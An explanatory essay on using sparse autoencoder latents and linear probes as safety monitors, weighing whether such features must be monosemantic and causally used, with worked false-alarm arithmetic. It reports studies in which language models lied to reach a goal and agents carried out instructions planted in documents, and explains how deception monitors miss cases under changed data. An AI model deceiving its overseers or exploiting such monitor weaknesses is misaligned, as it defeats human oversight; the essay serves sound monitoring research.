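# When a neural network feature is useful for safety monitoring: monosemanticity and causal use

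## Features, probes and safety monitors

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For every token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone running the model can record. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what those numbers represent. It can be used for safety monitoring, where an automatic check on the activations raises an alarm when, for example, a user seeks help with a cyberattack or the model is misleading the people it works for. Researchers have found features, which are neurons or directions in the activations that respond to such things. Not every feature makes a good alarm. According to one argument, a feature can serve as an alarm only if it represents a single property (it is monosemantic) and the model's behaviour depends on it (it is causally used).

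### Activations and directions

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the activations from the layer below and passes them on. Every token therefore has a vector, an ordered list of typically thousands of numbers, at every layer. In some of these vectors, each number is the output of one neuron. Some neurons come close to representing a single property, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a monitor that used the second one to detect cats would also respond to cars.

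Most work on features therefore concerns directions instead of single neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores a property as a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. When two properties are present at once, their directions add. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write this sum in *Toy Models of Superposition* as $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, where each $W$ is a direction and each $x$ is a strength. In the classic example, which uses vectors for single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". To read a property from an activation vector, now written $x$, one multiplies it entry by entry by the property's direction $w$ and adds up the products, which gives the dot product $w \cdot x$.

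### Superposition

An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions it can hold nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use this to represent more properties than they have dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five properties with two numbers. When all five were usually present, the network learned to store only the two most important. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Storing more properties this way causes interference, because one active property looks like a faint trace of its neighbours. Interference is less of a problem when properties are rare, since they are seldom active at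 the same time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, analyses three directions set at 120 degrees to one another, which lets two neurons represent three properties. Suppose the properties are fraud (0.5, 0.87), Korean text (0.5, −0.87) and web addresses (−1, 0). The first neuron outputs 0.5 for both a text about fraud and a text in Korean, so that neuron alone can't distinguish them. The dot product with the fraud direction is 1 for fraud and −0.5 for either of the others, so setting negative values to zero isolates fraud when only one property is present. But a Korean text about fraud gives (1, 0), which lowers the fraud reading to 0.5. If the text also contains web addresses at the same strength, the three directions cancel to (0, 0). An empty text gives the same output, so no method of reading these two neurons can recover the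 fraud.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two properties are represented by perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both properties even though the directions don't overlap. A layer with polysemantic neurons may therefore still contain directions that each represent a single property. Researchers have two main ways to find such directions.

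### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a larger one. Its job is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the usual recipe. In the first step an encoder computes a strength for every entry i in the dictionary:

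$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Entry i is active when the result is above zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active entries, each of which contributes its own direction $d_i$ in proportion to its strength (c is a constant vector):

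$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries and is weighted by λ. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can build the same vector in endless ways, and the penalty favours those that use few entries. The penalty also includes the length of each $d_i$, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without changing the reconstruction.

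Each entry in the dictionary is called an SAE latent. Nobody specifies in advance what a latent should stand for. After training, people or other language models look at the texts on which it is most active and propose a description. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of various sizes on a layer of 512 neurons and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about one, four and 34 million latents on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The dictionaries included latents for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, as well as for deception, flaws in computer code and bioweapons.

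These dictionaries are an incomplete inventory of the model. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and about 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never became active over ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues could check specificity, which is whether the property is present when the latent is active, by having another model grade the texts. Sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active whenever the property is present, was harder to check. An alarm built on a latent with low sensitivity would miss cases. Newer designs change how sparsity is produced. Shi and colleagues describe TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents, JumpReLU, which learns a separate cut-off for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries so that broad latents survive alongside narrow ones.

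### Linear probes

The other way starts from the property. A researcher collects texts with the property and texts without it, runs the model on all of them, records the activations and fits a classifier that separates the two groups. If the classifier is linear, it computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. That is a linear probe.

A probe uses almost the same formula as the SAE's encoder, applying a simple function to a dot product plus an offset, but its direction $w$ comes from a different source. An SAE learns its latents' directions by trying to reconstruct activations using few latents at a time, so a given direction may not match anything a safety team cares about. A probe learns its direction from labels, so it is about as good as they are. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions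 with Activation Probes* when they had GPT-4o write conversations with high and low stakes. In the first batch, particular words were associated with the level of stakes, and a probe could have learned the words instead. They redesigned the generation process and discarded examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by confounding words such as "trivial".

A dictionary can turn up properties that nobody thought to look for, while a probe needs someone to name the property and collect examples first. A successful probe shows that the property is decodable, meaning an outside classifier can read it from the activations, but not that the model uses it. A low probe score is also ambiguous, because the property may be absent or may be stored in a form the probe can't read. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, two independent properties share a single number, one pushing it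 up and the other pushing it down. A linear readout recovers at most half the variance of either property, however rare they are, whereas a readout that cuts off at zero recovers nearly all of it once they are rare enough.

### From a score to an alarm

Probes and latents both give one number per token, and a conversation may run to thousands of tokens. A monitor built on either must also combine these numbers, compare the result with a threshold, and act when the result crosses it.

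Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses a linear probe as the first of two checks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fit the probe to the activations of all the model's layers together. During training they average its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one unusual token can't get a conversation flagged. In use they replace this with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. If a conversation crosses the threshold, a separate language model that needs more computation checks it, and a weighted mix of the two scores decides the outcome. The probe can be very sensitive because its false alarms only lead to extra computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of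 queries for refusal.

The main advantage of using a probe as a monitor is that it needs little extra computation. The monitored model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only a dot product. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Using a separate model as the monitor takes about 8 billion, even if that model has only four billion parameters.

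Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use two thresholds. The monitor passes anything that scores below the lower one, flags anything that scores above the upper one and sends only the cases in between to a language model for a second check. In other systems, a person could do this check. With the software library presented in *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a probe can run inline, where it can stop a request partway through, or alongside the model, where it only observes and adds no delay.

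The rule for combining token scores affects how well a probe performs. McKenzie and colleagues compared the mean, the maximum, the last token's score and several weighted averages. The mean and two of the weighted averages did best, and the last token's score did consistently badly, probably because a conversation's stakes depend on all of it. The mean does very badly, however, at detecting a short attack in a long document.

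### Content and conduct

All the monitors described so far look for harmful content in the user's request or elsewhere in the exchange. A monitor can instead look at what the model itself is doing, such as deceiving its user or hiding a step it took. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools detected features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in the activations of its model Mythos Preview.

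A feature that responds to the topic of lying is easy to mistake for one that detects when a model is lying, because it will often respond when a model lies. But it will also respond to a crime novel. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about their own deception features, noting that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

A model's conduct is much harder to label than the content of a prompt. A careful reader can tell from the text alone whether a prompt asks for malware, but not whether a model is lying when it writes "all tests passed", because that depends on what the model had registered about the tests. Some conduct does leave a visible record. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) had a monitor predict whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a document it read, and the label came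 from what the agent did next. Gao treats properties of the input and future behaviour as separate targets, and evidence that a monitor detects one isn't evidence that it detects the other.

### Error rates, AUROC and unfamiliar data

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that don't, and the true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that do. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

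Researchers often summarise a detector without choosing a threshold at all, by means of the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick a harmful case and a harmless case at random. The AUROC is the probability that the harmful one gets the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every case perfectly has an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but is a poor measure of how an alarm will perform, because it averages over all thresholds and an operator can use only the strict ones. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues chose had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. When harm is rare, even a 1% false positive rate can produce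 far more false alarms than correct ones. If one conversation in ten thousand is harmful, a monitor with those rates produces 43 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones per million conversations.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Gao calculates that if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a harmless task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. In the experiment with planted instructions, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92. But with the threshold set for false alarms on 5% of cases, each comprising ten attempts at the same task, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the instruction at least once. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases beforehand, so the result is better treated as a warning than as a reliable estimate of the detection rate.

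All these figures hold only for data like those in the test. A detector's performance can collapse on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike those used to train or select it. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using the mean of its token scores. It missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts, but 99.13% of those planted in very long prompts full of ordinary code, because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average over so many. A probe trained in the same way, but scored by the peak of a running average, missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, though it raised false alarms on 13.55% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean. Part of the failure therefore came from averaging the token scores, which a cleaner feature alone would not have fixed.

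The most direct remedy is to train the monitor on examples from the setting where it will run. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 such examples improved their probes significantly. For a content monitor, a company can collect them from its own traffic. Confirmed cases of a deployed model deceiving its users are far scarcer, so a conduct monitor will mostly have to be trained on staged ones, and the first real case may well be out of distribution.

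## The argument that a safety feature must be monosemantic and causally used

A deception monitor has to detect something rare, and it has to go on doing so in situations unlike those its makers could test. The argument for demanding features that are monosemantic and causally used starts from these two difficulties:

1. An alarm is worth having only if it changes how likely the bad behaviour is.
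2. A feature with several meanings is also active in harmless cases, and when the bad behaviour is rare, those cases swamp the real ones.
3. A feature that only correlates with the behaviour may stop correlating when the inputs or the model change.
4. So a useful safety feature must be monosemantic and causally used.

Premise 2 is only about false alarms. A feature that is active only when a model lies may still be inactive during most lies, so the premise does not rule out misses. Premise 3 is mainly about misses, because once the feature stops tracking the behaviour, the behaviour can occur while the feature is inactive. The feature can then also be active in harmless cases, which causes false alarms.

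The conclusion has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a feature that lacks either property can't serve as an alarm. On the weak reading, each property is a reason to trust the alarm more, but a feature without them might still work. A safety team that accepted the strong reading would reject a probe with excellent test results until someone had shown that the model uses the probe's direction, while a team that accepted only the weak one might deploy the probe and keep testing it.

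### From a hope to two tests

Before researchers had found any features for deception, they hoped to monitor models for signs of it. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues wrote that they wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They proposed listing every feature in the model, which would be a large step towards showing that it has no mechanism for deception. Superposition makes such a list hard to produce. It also undermines the simpler method of checking whether a new input's activations point in a similar direction to those of known examples of deception. When unrelated properties have overlapping directions, an honest response can resemble a deceptive one. This argument is an early form of premise 2.

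Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* why good test results wouldn't be enough to support a claim such as "a model will never lie". Tests in machine learning usually measure average performance on one kind of data, whereas such a claim covers the worst case and data unlike any in the test. Olah called the plan of covering all behaviour with a complete set of features vague and highly speculative. In later work on Claude 3 Sonnet, even the largest dictionary of features that Templeton and colleagues trained was incomplete. It had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

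In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Olah and Adam Jermyn suggested looking for mechanisms for deliberate lying. They noted that a feature may represent a property of the input, intermediate knowledge or an action by the model. A monitor for lying would ideally use an action feature, because a feature that represents lying in the input could raise false alarms on crime novels.

Later that year, Bricken and colleagues set conditions for a good dictionary. People should be able to describe when each latent is active and how changing it affects the rest of the computation, and the two descriptions should agree. The latents should also account for much of what the layer does. They wrote that such a dictionary would make it possible to monitor the network for a particular feature. An SAE learns from activations alone, without considering their effects on the output, so a latent could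 reflect a pattern in the text that the network doesn't use. Testing the latent's effects provides an independent check.

Templeton and colleagues reduced this to two tests for an individual latent, specificity and influence on behaviour. The second test is whether changing the latent's strength produces behaviour that fits its label. For their safety-related latents, they listed the texts that activated each one most and showed in a series of examples that strengthening the latent pushed the model towards the matching behaviour.

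*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) turns monosemanticity and causal use into steps of a procedure. A researcher first looks for latents that respond selectively to a property and treats them only as candidates. The researcher then alters each candidate and counts it as a finding if the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. The findings are tested on unfamiliar data before anyone builds a monitor.

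### What the tests on Claude 3 Sonnet left open

Templeton and colleagues wrote that their paper "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They also thought their latents should not surprise anyone, because a model's training data include many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots. The texts that most activated a latent for "treacherous turns" included a complaint about a bait-and-switch in a company takeover and a remark that prosecutors need not keep their word, neither of which concerns the conduct of an AI.

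Templeton and colleagues' distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying helps to explain why the two tests don't settle whether a latent is useful for monitoring. If a latent is specific to lies, the model has information about lies. If strengthening the latent makes the model lie, the model is also capable of lying. But a monitor needs the latent to be active when the model lies without anyone intervening, and neither test measures that. Templeton and colleagues thought the more interesting question was when such latents become active, for example which ones are active during jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

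In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) put language models in a situation where lying helped them reach a goal, and the models lied. Latents that automatic labelling had tagged as "deception" were rarely active while the models lied. An alarm built on those latents would have missed most of the lies, even if it raised few false alarms.

Templeton and colleagues also named two ways their findings might mislead. First, the dictionary might create an illusion. A broad latent in one dictionary often splits into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary, and a different grouping of concepts related to dishonesty might have led to different conclusions. Second, a latent might not affect the model as the texts that activate it would suggest. They had seen no evidence of either problem. Requiring a safety feature to be monosemantic and causally used in effect rules out both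 errors, because the label must then fit everything the feature responds to, and the feature must do in the model what the label suggests.

### Rare deception and false alarms

Premise 1 is close to a definition of an alarm. Let D stand for a deceptive response, H for an honest one and A for an alarm. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(H \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(A \mid H)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(H)}$$

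The fraction on the far right is the odds of deception before the alarm, and the left side is the odds after it. The fraction between them, the likelihood ratio, is the share of deceptive responses that set off the alarm divided by the share of honest ones that do. If the ratio equals 1, the alarm does not change the odds.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 responses are deceptive, and that a feature is active on 90% of those and on 1% of the honest ones. The 1% is realistic, since *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes for sabotage and deception with other monitors at that false positive rate. The feature produces 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are correct. A cleaner feature that is active on the same 90% of deceptive responses but only 0.01% of honest ones would produce about 100 false alarms, and 47% of its alarms would be correct. The table shows these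 two cases, one in between, and two in which the feature is active on only 10% of deceptive responses.

| Deceptive responses caught | Honest responses flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct | Deceptive responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 10 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 | 0.1% | 90 |
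| 10% | 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 90 |

The feature in the top row satisfies premise 1. Its likelihood ratio is 90, so an alarm raises the odds of deception from 1:9,999 to about 1:111, which is still very low. For the argument to work, premise 1 must require a change in probability large enough to affect what the operator does.

How large that is depends on costs. Munigety assumed that in a customer-service system a missed error costs $50 and a false alarm $0.42. If acting on an alarm prevents the harm, acting saves money whenever the chance of a real case is above 0.42/50.42, or about 0.8%. The top-row feature is then just worth using, because its 90 correct alarms save $4,500 and its false alarms cost about $4,200. At $5 per false alarm, the threshold would be about 9%, and the same feature's false alarms would cost about $50,000. Where a cheap second check follows the first, as in Anthropic's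 system for blocking weapons requests, a false alarm costs little and a noisy feature can still be useful.

The effect of rarity depends on the false positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about defences against people who deceive others with AI, considers a case where one interaction in a thousand is an attack. If a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 0.1% of harmless interactions, 47.4% of its interventions are correct. That matches the cleaner feature in the table, because the attacks are ten times as common as the behaviour that feature detects and the false positive rate is ten times as high. The paper suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases. A deception monitor could similarly check only a model's reports on its own work, for example, if lies are more common there.

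Existing detectors have the same problem with rare events. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for noticing when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports a similar failure in language models that judge whether another model has hidden intentions, and warns that false alerts could overwhelm human auditors.

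Monosemanticity matters here because a second meaning can cause false alarms. Suppose a feature responds to both deception and Korean text. If 1% of honest responses are in Korean, they alone produce the 9,999 false alarms in the top row. The same feature would be nearly as good as a monosemantic one for a company whose users rarely write Korean, but useless for one whose users mostly do. The number of false alarms from a second meaning therefore depends on the traffic. The study of hijacked agents found a similar dependence. When 2% of cases were attacks, 11.7% of its detector's alerts were correct if all the other cases were ordinary harmless ones, but only 3.9% were correct if they were all harmless cases chosen to be hard to distinguish from attacks.

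Having a single meaning doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate either. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which a computer can identify from the characters alone. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That is a likelihood ratio of about 3,300, far better than the top-row feature's 90. But if only one token in 10,000 had been Arabic and the latent had been otherwise unchanged, Arabic would have made up about 25% of the tokens on which it was active. Arabic's share also depended on how active the latent was, rising from 25% of tokens when it was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active. A higher threshold would therefore reduce false positives, but it would also miss more Arabic tokens.

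A feature can also have a single meaning that is too broad for the alarm. Templeton and colleagues' latent for backdoors in software (hidden ways into a program) also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The latent captures one abstract idea across text and images, but those pictures would be false alarms for anyone looking for backdoors in code. Premise 2 therefore supports requiring few false alarms relative to how common the behaviour is. Monosemanticity helps with this if the feature's single meaning matches the behaviour being monitored.

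### Changing data and misses

Suppose that conditions change and the feature catches only 10% of deceptive responses instead of 90%, as in the last two rows of the table. The monitor then misses 90 of the 100 deceptive responses instead of 10. With the feature that flags 1% of honest responses, the total number of alarms falls from 10,089 to 10,009, which the operator would hardly notice because nearly all of the alarms were already false. With the cleaner feature, it falls from 190 to 110. The operator could easily see that drop, but could also easily mistake it for a decline in deception.

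The absence of an alarm also becomes less reassuring. With the noisier feature, the proportion of deceptive responses among those that raise no alarm rises from about one in 99,000 before the change to one in 11,000 after it, only slightly below the one in 10,000 for all responses.

A catch rate could fall like this if the feature tracked something that merely accompanied deception in the test data. If researchers make a model lie by instructing it to, every lie in the data comes with that instruction, and a probe may learn to detect the instruction. It will then score very well on similar data but miss lies the model tells without being told to. Further training of the model could also break the correlation between the feature and deception, even if users kept sending the same kinds of prompts.

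Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the underlying problem using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. In their example, a model refuses some requests, and someone can predict the refusals from the activations in one layer. This is evidence of association, but a different concept in an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusals. Changing the activations and finding that refusals change is evidence from intervention, which is on a higher rung. Counterfactual claims are higher still, such as the claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt it had answered. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could suggest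 more than the evidence supported.

Olah gives the example of an image recognition network that detects snouts, fur and eyes in one layer and dogs' heads in a later one. A linear probe on the earlier layer can combine the snout, fur and eye detectors to predict very accurately whether a picture contains a dog's head, although that layer may have no feature for one. The probe might well fail on a collage of snouts, fur and eyes that don't form a head. Yet the network does use those detectors, since it builds the head detector from them. To support an alarm, a feature must therefore play a part in the behaviour the alarm is meant to detect, and not just in something else the model does.

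Even then, causal use protects against misses only if the behaviour can't happen without the feature. Munigety's experiment tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". An SAE had latents for individual names in that role, and removing one of them lowered the model's preference for the corresponding name. Yet with 15 such latents removed at once, the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts, because it had other ways to reach the same answer. A model with other ways to produce a lie could likewise deceive someone while a causally used deception feature was inactive.

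Munigety also tested whether the latents' causal effect and their accuracy as detectors both survive a change in the sentence pattern. In the original sentences, removing a latent reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.89 logits on average (logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). After the change, the reduction was only 0.42, about half as large, but the latents' AUROC as detectors stayed at 1.00.

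This is weak evidence about deception monitors, since the model was small and the test was easy because the name didn't appear at all in the negative examples. The chosen latents were no longer the right ones to watch when the names were new. None of the ten was the most active latent for any new name, and three others took their place. That is expected of latents for single names, but a safety team could make the same mistake by choosing latents for the kinds of lie in its test set.

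There is also some evidence that features can still work on unfamiliar data. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, yet many of the latents responded appropriately to images. They found this encouraging but called it very preliminary.

### Necessary or merely helpful

The premises don't establish the strong reading. Premise 3 is only that a correlation *may* break, which is a reason to worry about a feature and test it further but doesn't prove that it will fail. Premise 2 rules out features that raise too many false alarms, but some features with several meanings will raise few enough if their other meanings are rare in the traffic. A monitor also needs only an indicator of the behaviour, which doesn't have to be a cause of it.

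The papers behind the argument also make weaker claims than the argument does. Bricken and colleagues wrote that a dictionary with interpretable activity and matching effects would make monitoring possible, which leaves open whether monitoring could work without these properties. Templeton and colleagues used their tests to check that they had interpreted a latent correctly. An operator who only wants to know whether to send a response for review doesn't need a correct interpretation if the alarms are accurate.

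Joshi and colleagues argue for stricter causal standards, but they ask less of a detector than of other tools. To edit one piece of a model's knowledge, a researcher needs to isolate the individual element that stores it. To sort cases into two classes, the researcher only needs to recover the model's features in some mixed form, as long as a flat boundary still separates the classes, so a direction that mixes several meanings can be enough. They still want more than this because a detector may work today for reasons nobody understands. In safety-critical uses, they argue, people have to ask why a method works and when it will stop working. This argument supports the weak reading, and it matters most when a monitor's operator can't collect real examples of what the monitor is meant to detect.

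Requiring both properties could also rule out good detectors. Among the ten name latents that Munigety examined most closely, the more selective ones tended to have smaller causal effects (correlation −0.56). Ten latents are too few to rule out chance, but if this pattern were general, a team that required both properties would often have to reject its most selective features.

A single detector that works in deployment without either property would refute the strong reading, and some monitors for harmful content appear to be examples. The weak reading is harder to test because it requires comparing features that have both properties with features that lack them, to see how much each group's detection rate falls on data that wasn't used to choose the features.

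## What monosemanticity is and how it is measured

Researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether a feature has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use. Researchers may call a unit monosemantic if it is active on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a particular concept, behaves in a way that a short description fits, plays a single causal role in the model's computation, or has no smaller components. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, a unit that is active only on texts about tunnels has a short description, but it may miss most texts about tunnels and so fail to detect the topic reliably.

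The paper argues that only two conditions define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting the unit must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria are either inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity or qualities that make a unit easier for people to understand.

That definition of monosemanticity includes a causal condition. Most published measurements examine when a latent is active, which cannot establish that condition. In the argument about alarms, causal use is a separate requirement, so the argument needs a narrower definition, under which a feature is monosemantic if everything that activates it is an instance of one property that people can understand.

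### A matter of degree and of description

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) expresses the narrower sense as a number. In a toy network, the experimenters know every property the network has to represent, so they can present each one alone and record how a neuron responds:

$$r = \frac{\max_j h(F_j)}{\delta + \sum_j \max(0, h(F_j))}$$

Here $h(F_j)$ is the neuron's activation when only property j is present, at strength 1, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is the strongest response divided by the sum of all positive responses, so it is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single property. A neuron with a response of 1 to fraud and 0.1 to each of five other properties scores about 0.67. Some of the paper's neurons scored exactly 1, but others had a range of lower scores, and the paper calls its cut-off for counting a neuron as monosemantic arbitrary.

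Shi and colleagues give an example of two neurons that store fraud, Korean text and web addresses. The first neuron outputs 0.5 for fraud and 0.5 for Korean, so it scores 0.5. A unit that reads along the fraud direction and sets negative values to zero scores 1, but its output drops by half when a text about fraud is in Korean. The score doesn't reflect this drop because it tests one property at a time.

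The score also depends on which properties are on the list. A neuron that responds equally to algebra and geometry scores 0.5 if the list contains both, but 1 if the list contains only mathematics. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, so researchers rely on descriptions instead. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* says the assumption of monosemanticity is difficult to state precisely. It tries to state it as the claim that every variable the model represents has a single meaning in a good description, but this wording leaves open what makes a description good.

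At one extreme, a description can be as narrow as a single word. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines latents that are active on one vocabulary item and its variants. A latent for the word "lie" would be highly monosemantic but would not catch a model that states a falsehood without using the word.

A description can also be too broad. Imagine a latent that is active on betrayal wherever it occurs, whether in a novel, a news report or a model's own plan to deceive its operators. Suppose that out of a million conversations, 5,000 contain a betrayal in a story or news report and 100 contain a plan by the model to betray someone. If the latent is active in all of these and no others, every conversation it flags contains a betrayal, but the model is planning one in only about 2% of them. The latent already has a single meaning, so making it more monosemantic wouldn't help.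 Monitoring for the model's own plans requires a narrower latent, or another signal that distinguishes those plans from the betrayals the model reads or writes about.

Templeton and colleagues' latent for treacherous turns looks like a real case. The texts that activated it most included the ones about the takeover and the prosecutors, and a complaint about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market, all of which describe betrayal in a loose sense.

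### Rating texts against a description

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity by having Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well a latent's description matched texts on which the latent was active. A rating of 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the text, 1 that it was only vaguely related or related to a part far from the words on which the latent was active, 2 that it was loosely related to those words, and 3 that it identified them cleanly. The researchers collected about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, which they had described as the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions.

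The ratings showed a close match with the descriptions when the latents were strongly active, and a worse match as the activity weakened. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and the transit latent was weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues chose these four latents because their meanings were straightforward, so a typical latent may well match its description less closely.

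They offered several explanations. The model might use a latent's strength to represent its confidence that the concept is present. The latent might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The SAE might have separated the model's features imperfectly, or overlapping directions might interfere inside the model itself. The latent's description might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly when the latent is weakly active.

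How a monitor should use the latent depends on which explanation is right. Raising the threshold removes doubtful cases if strength represents confidence, but if strength represents how typical an example is, it removes unusual cases that may be just as harmful. Templeton and colleagues noted that the texts that most activate their bias latents are often blunt racist screeds, while weaker activity can correspond to subtler discrimination, which an alarm that ignored weak activity would then miss. The researchers weren't too worried about weak activity because strong activity has the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is sensible for explaining the model, but a monitor may need to catch the cases that are hardest to notice.

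### Automated interpretability

Rating activations by hand is too slow for a dictionary with millions of latents, so automated interpretability uses a language model instead. The model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. Then the same model, or another one, uses the description to predict the latent's activity on new texts. The score increases with the accuracy of these predictions.

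Templeton and colleagues used this method to compare 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons, with Claude 3 Opus as both the writer and the predictor. On average, the latents were significantly more interpretable, and they were also more specific on the scale from 0 to 3. The researchers inspected 50 of each by hand and found that the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. For 82% of the latents they sampled, no neuron's activity had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's, so most of these latents weren't simply copies of clean neurons. These results are good evidence that SAEs produce cleaner units than neurons, but an average over 100 latents doesn't establish that any particular one is clean enough for an alarm.

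*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used version of the score. The language model predicts only whether the latent is active somewhere in each text, and the score is the share of texts it gets right. In principle, this lowers the score of a latent that is inactive on texts that match its description. But if most of the inactive texts in the test are about unrelated things, they are easy to predict. A latent for fraud could then get a nearly perfect score despite missing half of all frauds, because the test would contain few of the frauds it misses.

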